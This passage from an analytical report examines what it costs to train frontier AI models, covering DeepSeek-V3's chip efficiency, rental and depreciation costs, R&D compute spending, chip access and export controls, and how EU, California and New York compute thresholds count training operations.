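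The $5.576 million leaves out earlier research and experiments, and the $2 rate is an assumption, not a price DeepSeek reports having paid. It was reasonable at the time for a customer with a long contract. One-year H100 contracts cost $1.90 to $2.10 in the last quarter of 2024, according to SemiAnalysis' survey. On-demand H100s cost around $3, which would have made the total $8.4 million. At Ornn's September 2026 rate, the run would cost $9.1 million.

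DeepSeek's realised speed was about 343 trillion FLOP/s per chip by the 6ND rule. Zhao and colleagues count the operations more fully and get 250 billion per token, compared with 222 billion under the 6ND rule. The extra 28 billion is roughly what attention should add in a model of this design. On their count, each chip performed about 386 trillion FLOP/s, or 39% of the BF16 peak. For Llama 3.1 405B, the fuller count is less than 1% higher than the 6ND figure.

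So even with FP8, DeepSeek's chips were at best about as fast as Meta's, which averaged 400 trillion FLOP/s in BF16.

Communication is a large part of the explanation. In each of DeepSeek-V3's mixture-of-experts layers, a router sends every token to eight of 256 experts, which DeepSeek spread over 64 GPUs in eight servers. Tokens therefore constantly travel between servers and back. These transfers took about as long as the calculations, which limited how much time faster arithmetic could save.

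DeepSeek avoided most of the waiting by having the chips calculate on one batch of tokens while they exchanged data for another. But managing the exchange took up to 20 of each chip's 132 streaming multiprocessors, leaving about 85% of the chip for the model's arithmetic. The 343 trillion FLOP/s is 41% of that remaining part's BF16 peak.

The H800's slow links made this harder, because Nvidia had cut their bandwidth from 900 to 400 GB/s to comply with export rules. Splitting each matrix across the chips in a server, as Meta did, would have been inefficient on these links, so DeepSeek avoided it. DeepSeek also limited each token to experts in at most four servers, so that it crosses the network between servers at most four times. The links inside each server, which are still faster than that network, can then pass the token to several experts.

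The H800's tensor cores keep only about 14 bits of precision when they add up the products of 8-bit (FP8) numbers. In a test with 4,096 terms per sum, this produced errors of up to nearly 2%. DeepSeek therefore moved the partial sums to the chip's ordinary arithmetic units after every 128 terms and continued the addition there in 32 bits.

DeepSeek's two papers differ on how much this slows training. The technical report describes the extra work as minor, because one group of threads can multiply while another moves its sums. Five months later, Zhao and colleagues listed the same data movement among the hardware limitations that reduce efficiency, and asked chip makers to apply the scaling factors inside the tensor cores, as Blackwell does. Neither paper reports how much time was lost. DeepSeek kept attention in higher precision, so it gained nothing from FP8.

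The same model would probably have trained even more slowly on these H800s in BF16. Sending tokens to the experts in FP8 halved the data sent in that direction, though the results came back in BF16. Storing activations in FP8 also saved memory, which helped DeepSeek fit the model without splitting its matrices.

### Which inputs move the bill most

The amount of training compute affects the cost of a run more than any other input, and it depends heavily on the model's design. Llama 3.1 405B needs almost ten times as many operations per token as DeepSeek-V3, by Zhao and colleagues' count. For a run at a fixed compute threshold, the amount of compute is already set, so the other inputs determine the cost.

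The table starts from a training run of 10^25 FLOP on H100s in BF16, which costs $16.5 million at 40% utilisation and $2.35 per GPU-hour with no lost time. Each row changes one input. The B200's rent is 1.3 times the H100's, as in SemiAnalysis' composite indexes, which is the most favourable case for the newer chip.

| Input | Range | Bill | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 60% to 20% | $11.0–33.0 million | 3.0 |
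| Hourly rent | $1.70 to $3.53 | $11.9–24.8 million | 2.1 |
| Chip | B200 to H100 | $9.7–16.5 million | 1.7 |
| Number format | FP8 with a 25% saving, to BF16 | $12.4–16.5 million | 1.3 |
| Productive share of the time | 97% to 78% | $17.0–21.2 million | 1.2 |

Utilisation ranks first only because its range, 20% to 60%, is so wide. Erben and colleagues give that range for language models in general, and even Meta did not get above 43% when training Llama 3.1 405B on H100s. With Epoch AI's narrower range of 30% to 50% for large runs, the cost varies from $13.2 million to $22.0 million, a factor of 1.7, so the rental price is the bigger uncertainty for an experienced developer. The choice of chip could also move up or down the ranking, since Ornn's prices shrink the B200's advantage to a few per cent.

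The effects multiply when several inputs change together. At 60% utilisation and $1.70 an hour, the run would cost $8 million, and at 20% and $3.53 an hour, it would cost $50 million. A small developer is more likely to pay close to the higher figure, because it has fewer engineers to tune the software and often cannot commit to the long contracts that lower the rent.

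## What a developer must pay beyond one run

Renting the chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP costs between $8 million and $50 million. A company that wants to compete with the leading labs needs far more money, because it must also pay for experiments, discarded models and staff, and often has to commit to the hardware for years. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Only about a tenth of that paid for the final training runs of the models it released.

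### What the largest runs cost up to 2023

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed history of these costs in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*. They selected 41 models from Epoch AI's database of notable models, all released between October 2015 and the end of 2023 and among the ten largest by training compute at release. They combined these with 142 historical prices for 24 kinds of chip, including 52 purchase prices and 90 cloud rental prices.

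"The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models" estimates the cost of each model's final training run as the amortised cost of the hardware, meaning the value it lost during the run, plus the cost of electricity. This total grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Pricing the same runs at cloud rental rates gives almost the same growth, 2.5-fold a year, but the individual costs are about twice as high.

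The most expensive model in the data is OpenAI's GPT-4, at $40 million, followed by Google's Gemini Ultra at $30 million. These estimates are much less certain than the growth rate. For a model trained on GPUs, the true cost could be 0.3 to 4 times the estimate, or $12 million to $160 million for GPT-4.

The amortised method also tends to give low figures for developers who rent. Meta's logbook for its OPT-175B model records a cost of $2,500 an hour for 793.5 hours, or $1.98 million. The rental method gives $1.5 million for that run, and the amortised method gives only $0.7 million.

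### Buying a cluster to use it once

The hardware that trained GPT-4 cost about $800 million to buy, 20 times the amortised cost of the run. To get from one number to the other, Cottier and colleagues first work out what each chip is worth when training starts, and then how much of that value the run uses up:

start value = acquisition cost ÷ 10^(0.14 × years since the chip became available)

amortised cost ≈ start value × (GPU-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10

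The 0.14 is an estimate of how fast GPU price-performance improves, in powers of ten per year. At that rate, a chip loses about 28% of its value each year. The 8,760 is the number of hours in a year.

Take a run of 10^25 FLOP on 3,250 H100s, which lasts 90 days at 40% utilisation. A full H100 system cost about $34,000 per chip in 2023, and Cottier and colleagues add 23% for the network between servers, which makes $42,000. The cluster therefore costs $137 million. A year later each chip is worth about $30,400. The run takes 7.0 million GPU-hours, so its amortised cost is

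$30,400 × (7.0 million ÷ 8,760) × 0.32 ≈ $8 million.

Electricity adds about $1 million at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The developer needs $137 million for a run that is counted as $9 million in this kind of accounting, and the rest of the spending has value only if the developer can use the chips for something else or rent them out. The building is an additional cost, since the study excludes data-centre infrastructure other than the cluster itself.

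The result doesn't depend much on the depreciation rate within the range Cottier and colleagues consider plausible. Lowering the rate from 0.14 to 0.10 reduces costs by 15% on average, and raising it to 0.18 increases them by 10%. At a higher rate, the chip is worth less when the run starts but loses a larger share of its value during the run, and these effects partly cancel.

Amortised cost is a poor guide to what a newcomer has to pay during a shortage. Scarcity helps chips hold their value, which lowers the amortised cost for companies that already own them, but it also raises the rent for everyone else. H100 rents fell by only about 8% a year between early 2023 and March 2026. If the chips had lost value at that rate, the hardware charge in the example would be $2.6 million, but renting the same GPU-hours in March 2026 would have cost $16.5 million.

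### Experiments, discarded models and staff

A developer also needs compute to test ideas on smaller models before the final run, and for large runs that fail. Cottier and colleagues estimate, from only a few cases, that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as its final run, with a median of 2.2. The smaller versions of GPT-3 alone add 14% to the compute of its main run. Smaller models took about 63% of the compute for BLOOM, an open model by a research collaboration, and Meta's researchers put the total cost of OPT-175B at roughly twice that of its largest run.

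Staff are the other large cost. For GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, the researchers counted the contributors named in each model's paper, estimated how much of their time went into the project, and assumed median pay of $330,000 a year including shares. Staff made up 29% to 49% of total development cost, or 19% to 33% excluding shares. Gemini Ultra is at the top of the range partly because its paper lists 941 contributors and Google gets its own chips cheaply, which lowers the hardware cost.

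The amortised hardware cost of GPT-4's whole development was about $90 million. If hardware made up 47% to 64% of the total, as it did across the four models, GPT-4 cost between $140 million and $190 million to develop. This may be why OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put its training cost at "more than" $100 million (Fortune, 2024), although he didn't specify what the figure covered.

Newer evidence suggests that the final run has become a smaller share of the cost. When the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai listed their shares in January 2026, they disclosed their spending on research compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared these totals with the estimated cost of the final runs for models released about a quarter later. They priced the runs at $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour and mostly assumed 15% to 35% utilisation.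 The last two columns are calculated from their figures.

| Company and period | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs | Final runs | R&D compute ÷ final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | 10.4 |
| MiniMax, Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | 4.4 |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | 8.1 |

The margins of error are wide. One video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's final-run spending, and its estimated cost ranges from $5 million to $51 million.

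These multiples are higher than the 1.2 to 4 that Cottier and colleagues found, but they include all of a company's research in the period, such as synthetic data and models that it never released. They also measure dollars, and since experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, the final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations than of the spending.

Training with 10^25 FLOP on H100s cost $23 million in September 2026. At the same ratios, a developer whose final run costs that much would spend $100 million to $240 million on research compute in total.

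A follower may be able to skip some of this. Leading labs have to try many ideas to find the few that work at scale. Others can learn which ideas work from publications, from rumours, or through distillation, which means training on the output of the leaders' models. Denain and Wu point out that followers should then spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, and Anthropic says it also extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude for distillation. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

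### Whether any run has cost a billion dollars

Cottier and colleagues extended their trend from GPT-4 and forecast that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. That date is a few weeks away, and no public estimate has reached $1 billion.

For a while, costs were above the trend. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million H100-hours to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, at a cost of $490 million. On trend, the cost would have been about $310 million by then. Epoch AI got the same cost from rental prices as from depreciation plus electricity, but both calculations use the same estimate of GPU-hours, which is based on vague statements by xAI.

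Since then the record cost seems to have stalled. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* finds that the cost of the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database had grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4 by July 2026. That puts it at about $400 million in 2023 dollars, compared with $740 million if the trend had held, which would be consistent with Grok 4 still holding the record.

The database can only include runs that outsiders can estimate, though. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges that data on closed frontier models has been limited since early 2025. A lab may have spent a billion dollars on a run without disclosing it. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, according to Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Pretraining with 10^26 FLOP costs a little over $200 million at September's rental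 prices, so billion-dollar runs can't have been common at Anthropic.

Some forecasts from inside the industry were less accurate. In 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected billion-dollar models in 2024 and thought there might be a $10 billion model by 2025.

Total spending on compute kept growing while the cost of the largest known run did not. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's. But OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion of its $9.7 billion in total expenses on research compute in 2025.

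In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been growing threefold a year. These totals include the cost of running models for users, so they overstate what a new developer would need for research. Even so, the cost of Grok 4's final training run would have covered less than three weeks of OpenAI's research compute in 2025.

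### How cheaper compute helps the leaders too

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why cheaper training doesn't necessarily help small developers catch up. They describe a model's performance as

performance = f_a(f_h(investment)),

where f_h converts dollars into operations and f_a converts operations into performance. Better chips improve f_h, and better training methods improve f_a.

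Either improvement lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance, so more developers can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. It also gives a better model to a developer who spends as much as before, which they call the performance effect. Both terms come from earlier work on training data by Tucker and colleagues, *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020).

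Suppose a large lab, a medium-sized company and a university group all keep their budgets constant. As training gets cheaper, the lab is the first to develop a new capability. The company can reproduce it a few years later, and eventually the university group can too. But by then the lab has moved on to capabilities that neither of the others can afford. The order only changes if performance hits a ceiling. For example, programs that recognise handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so spending more would barely improve them.

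The change from the A100 to the H100 gives a rough test of the argument. Including the cost of the server, the H100 delivered 1.1 to 1.7 times as much useful training per dollar as the A100, depending on the number format and on how well the software used the chip. In the two years between the launches, the budget for the largest runs rises 5.8-fold if it grows 2.4-fold a year. The table compares a small developer on a constant budget with a leader that starts with ten times as much and increases its budget 2.4-fold a year. Compute is shown as a multiple of the small developer's compute on A100s.

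| | On A100s | On H100s, same budget | On H100s, budget up 5.8-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small developer | 1 | 1.1–1.7 | – |
| Leader | 10 | 11–17 | 63–98 |

The H100 improved access only slightly, making a fixed number of operations 9% to 41% cheaper. The leader got the same saving and also increased its budget several times over, so the small developer went from having a tenth of the leader's compute to less than 2%. The later move to Blackwell cut prices more, but the leaders' budgets have grown faster still. OpenAI's computing power increased about fourfold a year through 2025, while AI chips have historically become only about 30% more cost-effective a year, according to Epoch AI.

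Better training methods probably spread capabilities faster than better chips do. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of the price. Some of that saving came from hardware, but the H100 offered a far smaller saving over the A100.

Only f_h changes the price of reaching a legal compute threshold. If a better method halves the operations needed for some capability, more developers can build it while staying further below the threshold.

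Pilz and colleagues also discuss factors that their simple model leaves out. Leading labs increasingly keep their methods secret, and some design their own chips, so they gain more than others from the same progress. But when a developer publishes a model's parameters, people who could never have paid to train the model can use its capabilities.

### Why money may not be enough to get chips

A developer can have the budget for a run and still be unable to get the chips. How many chips it needs in one place depends on how long it can wait. Finishing 10^25 FLOP in 90 days takes about 3,250 H100s, and finishing 10^26 FLOP takes about 32,500. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for three to five and a half months. Grok 4's 246 million GPU-hours would occupy about 114,000 H100s for 90 days.

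Developers can rarely rent a cluster of this size without a long commitment. In the spring of 2026, SemiAnalysis found that smaller labs, which had mostly rented for one to three years, were increasingly trying to sign for more than four. They were also agreeing to pay over 20% in advance, which had been unusual for such long contracts. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, a 90-day run on 3,250 H100s would cost $14 million, while renting them for four years would cost $228 million, with $46 million due in advance at 20%.

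These payments are significant even for large labs. Anthropic used up $5.6 billion of cash in 2024, nearly $3 billion more than it had projected. More than half of that was a one-off payment for data centre access, according to a person who saw its investor pitch, in a report quoted in Where's Your Ed At's *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services*.

A developer needs good credit as well as cash. A GPU cloud company usually borrows to build a large cluster, and its lenders want to know that the customer will still be paying in five years. SemiAnalysis describes a common solution in which one of the biggest cloud companies signs the contract and resells the capacity to an AI lab, so that the lender relies on the cloud company's credit rating instead of the lab's. Leading labs can attract huge sums. Epoch AI identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme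 that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. A start-up without a track record or a sponsor would find it much harder to secure such financing.

During the shortage of early 2026, price hardly mattered because other customers had already taken almost all the capacity. Some renters divided up their clusters and sublet them. Developers who wanted chips for training faced much of their competition from companies that serve AI to users, which can earn money from the chips straight away. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts annual growth in the world's capacity to generate tokens at three to four times and growth in demand at about ten times. The surplus that The Information reported in November may have made capacity easier to get, at least on Blackwell chips.

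Ownership of AI compute is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and Meta about a tenth. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Google therefore both supplies Anthropic and competes with it, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, now does the same. Anthropic agreed to rent xAI's entire Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic spent on compute in 2025.

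### Export controls

Chinese developers also face US restrictions on which chips they can buy. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with an early version of these rules. It has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower links between chips, so the restriction lowers utilisation.

Denain and Wu allow for this by assuming 15% to 35% utilisation on the H800, lower than the default in Epoch AI's database. If utilisation falls from 40% to 25%, a run needs 60% more GPU-hours. DeepSeek-V3's run reached about 35% of the 16-bit peak, so DeepSeek lost less than that, and the control on bandwidth raised the cost of the run modestly. The limit on how many chips DeepSeek could connect was probably a more serious obstacle to a larger run.

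Chinese companies have also been able to rent Nvidia chips in overseas data centres instead of importing them. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule could greatly affect companies that own few chips. MiniMax uses only cloud services for its research compute, and Z.ai appears to rely mainly on outside providers. How much the rule affects them depends on where those providers keep their chips.

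The effect of these controls is hard to separate from that of a lack of money. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Most of them could not match the American labs' spending even if they could buy any chip they wanted.

### The compute outside the leading labs

The strongest evidence that access is still fairly open is that the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation then, counting each chip by its peak speed relative to an H100.

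| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 1.7 million | Rented from cloud companies |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| xAI | 0.6–0.7 million | Mostly its own Colossus data centres |
| Google DeepMind | under half of Google's 4 million | Parent company |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | roughly half of Meta's 2.3 million | Mostly parent company |

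The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta are little more than guesses, because nobody outside those companies knows how they divide their chips between frontier AI and other work. The world total of running chips depends on how quickly buyers install new ones. If installation takes six months instead of three, only about 12 million chips were running and the five labs' share was higher.

Still, more than half of the 16 million H100-equivalents leaves over 8 million. A run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days needs 32,500 H100s, or 0.4% of those 8 million. A physical shortage of chips alone therefore can't limit the number of developers capable of such a run to five. Reflection AI, a much smaller company, obtained about 10,500 GB300s for the reinforcement learning of its Beam model.

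Most of the 8 million are already in use, however. Companies use them to recommend posts and videos, run open-weight models and generate images, and some belong to smaller AI companies. They are also spread over many data centres, and a cluster built to answer users' questions may lack the fast network that training needs. A developer could get some of this capacity by paying more than its current users, but in 2026 it also had to bid against OpenAI and Anthropic.

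The two labs are taking a growing share of the world's AI compute. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the two labs start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute each year, while the world total triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. Epoch AI doubts that growth can continue at this pace for that long, because once the labs use most of the world's chips, their compute can grow only as fast as the industry builds new chips. Spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

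## How compute thresholds count operations

The EU's rules and the state laws in California and New York count all operations equally regardless of precision, so a developer that trains with 8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic can reach a threshold at lower cost. The EU also counts some computation that the 6ND rule omits, such as generating private training data, but excludes failed experiments, which may cost a developer more than the final run.

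### The thresholds in December 2026

Each rule covers only models trained with more than the stated amount of compute. The last column gives the cost of that much compute on H100s at 40% utilisation and September's rental price of $3.28 an hour.

| Rule | Training compute | Other conditions | Status | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10^23 FLOP | Generates language, or images or video from text | Applies since August 2025 | $230,000 |
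| EU, presumed systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | Is a general-purpose model | Applies since August 2025 | $23 million |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | In force since January 2026 | $230 million |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Takes effect in January 2027 | $230 million |

The 10^23 figure is a rule of thumb from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not legally binding. The Commission estimated that eight models with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters each took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train. A model above 10^23 still falls outside the rules if it can do only a narrow task, such as transcribing speech.

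The AI Act itself sets the threshold of 10^25 operations. Developers whose models exceed it must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. But exceeding the threshold only creates a presumption that these duties apply. The European Commission's FAQ explains that a developer can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers who break these rules.

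California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has two tiers. Any developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Only those with more than $500 million in revenue, including affiliates' revenue, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A start-up with less revenue could therefore spend $230 million of its investors' money on a training run without needing such a framework.

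The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) copies these definitions but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The governor signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 and the amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

Federal rules once used 10^26 too. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models above that threshold, and the AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 would have restricted the export of closed models' parameters above it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the Commerce Department announced that May that it was rescinding the framework. Congress has not enacted a compute threshold since.

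### Who can change the figures

The Commission can change the EU's threshold without new legislation, and the AI Act requires it to do so when technology makes this necessary. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany have pushed for a higher figure to ease the burden on their own companies. An internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. But in April, Bertuzzi (2026) found in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to an update.

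The AI Act's compute threshold still appears to be 10^25 operations. The EU amended the Act in May 2026, but European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated this October) describes the amendments as a response to problems such as missing technical standards.

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26, which would match the threshold in the American states. They argue that a threshold of 10^25 covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and that regulators can examine only a limited number of models thoroughly. They acknowledge an argument for lowering the threshold, since better training methods let developers reach the same capabilities with less compute.

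In California, the Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but it can only make recommendations to the legislature. It must prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that developers can apply before they start training. A fixed number of operations is easy to apply before training because developers plan their compute in advance.

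### Estimating the total

Developers can estimate training compute for the EU from chip use (the hardware-based approach) or from the operations in each pass through the model (the architecture-based approach). For a dense language model, the architecture-based approach gives the 6ND rule.

The hardware-based approach gives the wrong total if utilisation and peak speed refer to different number formats. DeepSeek-V3's 35% utilisation is relative to the 16-bit peak. A developer who applied it to the 8-bit peak would get 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the correct total.

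Counting operations on the chips can also overstate the total because training software often saves memory by discarding intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculating them during the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass adds 2 FLOP per parameter and token to the usual 6, which raises the count by a third. The Commission lets developers exclude this recomputation.

The Commission accepts any method the developer believes is accurate within 30%. A developer that estimates 9 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used up to 1.17 × 10^25 and crossed the 10^25 threshold. The whole margin of error falls below the threshold only if the estimate is under about 7.7 × 10^24.

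The two methods can differ by more than that. In a comparison of 23 models, Erben and colleagues found that the two estimates typically differed by a factor of about 1.4. They propose that developers report both estimates and use the harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower one. For estimates of 8 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25, the harmonic mean is 9.9 × 10^24, just below the EU threshold, while the ordinary average is 1.05 × 10^25, just above it.

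Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware-based approach for regulation because it reveals less about a model's design and a cloud company could help check it. However, it cannot easily separate different kinds of work done on the same chips, which is a problem because the Commission's rules exclude several kinds of work from the total.

A developer's first estimate often has to be a forecast, because the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross 10^25 operations. Erben and colleagues think developers usually find out one to three weeks before pretraining begins.

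### What goes into the total

For the 10^23 criterion, the Commission counts only the computation that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. It uses a broader total for the 10^25 threshold, because the AI Act refers to cumulative computation and names synthetic data generation as an example of what this includes. The table compares this broader total with the one Erben and colleagues proposed.

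| Activity | Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating reusable synthetic data | Counts, unless the data is public | Does not count |
| Failed experiments and exploratory research | Does not count | Does not count |
| Training the larger model used for distillation | Does not count | Does not count |
| Building a mixture of experts from existing models | Counts the training of all of them | Counts the training of the largest |

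The disagreement about synthetic data can have a large effect. Generating a token takes a forward pass, or 2 FLOP per parameter, while training on it takes 6. The Commission also counts the samples that a developer throws away. If a model of the same size writes the data and the developer keeps a share f of it, then

generation compute ÷ training compute on the kept data = 1 ÷ (3f).

In the Commission's example, the developer keeps 10 of 100 samples, so generating the data would take 3.3 times as much compute as training on it.

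Erben and colleagues would leave out the computation used to generate reusable data, because a developer who bought the same data would not have to count any. They would count the computation used to generate data that is useful only to the model being trained. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move in training and about 10^11 FLOP to learn from it. Counting only the parameter updates would miss more than 99% of this computation.

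The same applies to reinforcement learning for language models. If the chips that trained Reflection AI's Beam averaged 12% of their 16-bit peak during reinforcement learning, the model's total training compute would reach 10^25 FLOP, three times its pretraining compute. The real average may have been lower, but we can't tell which side of the threshold such a model is on by applying 6ND to pretraining alone.

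Other kinds of post-training barely affect the total. For Tülu 405B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, tuning on preferences between pairs of answers took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, or 1/80,000 of the compute used to train the original model. This tuning raised the average benchmark score from 58.2 to 61.2, so a compute threshold can miss some improvements that take little compute.

Distillation is a bigger gap. A lab could train a very large model, use it to teach a smaller one, and leave the large model's training compute out of the smaller one's total. The smaller model could then stay below 10^25 even if it were nearly as capable, and the stricter rules would apply only if the Commission designated it individually.

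In the EU, a company that adapts someone else's model takes on a provider's obligations only if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, a third of that compute would cost about $8 million on rented H100s.

California and New York count the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. Their definitions don't mention synthetic data or experiments, so a developer close to their 10^26-operation threshold has less guidance than one close to the EU threshold.

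### Whether an 8-bit operation should count less

The Commission's guidelines tell developers to count all operations equally, whatever their precision. The state laws refer to "integer or floating-point operations" and don't weight them by precision either. The EU threshold refers only to floating-point operations, which makes it less clear how to count training in an integer format.

Erben and colleagues support counting operations equally regardless of precision because precision has little effect on what a model learns from a given number of operations. By their account, a model trained in 32-bit arithmetic performs only marginally better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations. But lower-precision operations are cheaper, so a developer with $20 million to spend on H100s might cross 10^25 FLOP only by using FP8.

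US export rules for chips use a different count. They rate a chip by its total processing performance, which is its peak speed in trillion operations per second multiplied by the bits per operation, using the number format that gives the highest result. Epoch AI uses the same measure to compare chips. An A100 scores about 5,000, just above the limit of 4,800 that the Commerce Department set in 2023, and an H100 scores about 15,800. Weighting by bits makes sense for a chip because the same hardware can usually do twice as many operations on numbers half as long.

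A law could treat training runs the same way by taking a 16-bit operation as the unit:

adjusted compute = Σ (operations × bits ÷ 16).

If a developer performs 80% of a run's operations in FP4 and the rest in BF16, the adjusted total is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 = 40% of the raw count. The developer could therefore perform 2.5 × 10^25 operations before the adjusted total reaches a threshold of 10^25.

There are some good arguments for counting low-precision operations as less than 16-bit ones. When the EU chose 10^25, large runs mostly used 16-bit arithmetic, so the threshold was in effect a number of 16-bit operations. If all operations count equally, developers with smaller budgets can reach the threshold as they adopt shorter formats. A model can also learn somewhat less from each low-precision operation.

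But weighting operations by bits would reduce the count for low-precision training far too much. Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Ultra largely in FP4, and matching the slightly lower loss of BF16 would take roughly 14% more tokens. Each operation therefore contributed perhaps an eighth less to training than it would have in BF16, but bit weighting would count each FP4 operation as three-quarters less. A developer could then stay under a threshold by switching to a lower-precision format while giving up very little capability.

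An adjusted count would also be harder to check, because a single run uses several formats in different layers and stages. If the concern is that cheaper arithmetic lets developers who are too small to be covered reach the threshold, raising the threshold is simpler than discounting their operations.

Equal counting is harder to apply when a format removes operations. BitNet, an experimental design, restricts parameters to two values, so additions can replace most multiplications in a matrix product. Erben and colleagues suggest that its training compute could be as low as 0.16ND instead of 6ND. They divide 6 by 38.3, the ratio of energy used, so their figure reflects energy use rather than the number of operations. If every multiplication disappeared and every addition remained, the count would fall by only half, to 3ND.

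### Thresholds in dollars

Some bills added a cost test to the compute threshold. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), an earlier version of the RAISE Act, used the same two figures. It also covered models below those thresholds if they were distilled from a frontier model and their own training compute cost more than $5 million.

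Under the New York bill, developers would have priced the final run at the average published rate for US cloud computing when training began. Owning cheap chips, as Google does, would therefore not have lowered the calculated cost. But that cost would have depended on which published prices the developer averaged. In mid-October 2026, 10^26 FLOP on H100s cost $192 million at the rate for completed rentals and $248 million at the median advertised rate.

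The number format also affects whether a run crosses a dollar threshold. At SemiAnalysis' index prices from April 2026, a run of 10^26 FLOP on B200s in BF16 would cost about $116 million. If FP8 saved 25%, the cost would fall to $87 million and the model would no longer be covered, even though the number of operations was the same. A dollar test also favours efficient developers, who pay less for the same training.

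When a law requires both conditions, the lowest amount of compute it covers is

max(10^26 FLOP, $100 million ÷ price per FLOP).

At September's H100 price, 10^26 FLOP costs $230 million, so the cost test makes no difference. If the price fell by a third each year, in line with the recent trend in chips' performance per dollar, the cost test would start to matter after about two years. From then on, the effective compute threshold would rise as compute got cheaper, and developers with less than $100 million to spend on a run would stay exempt.

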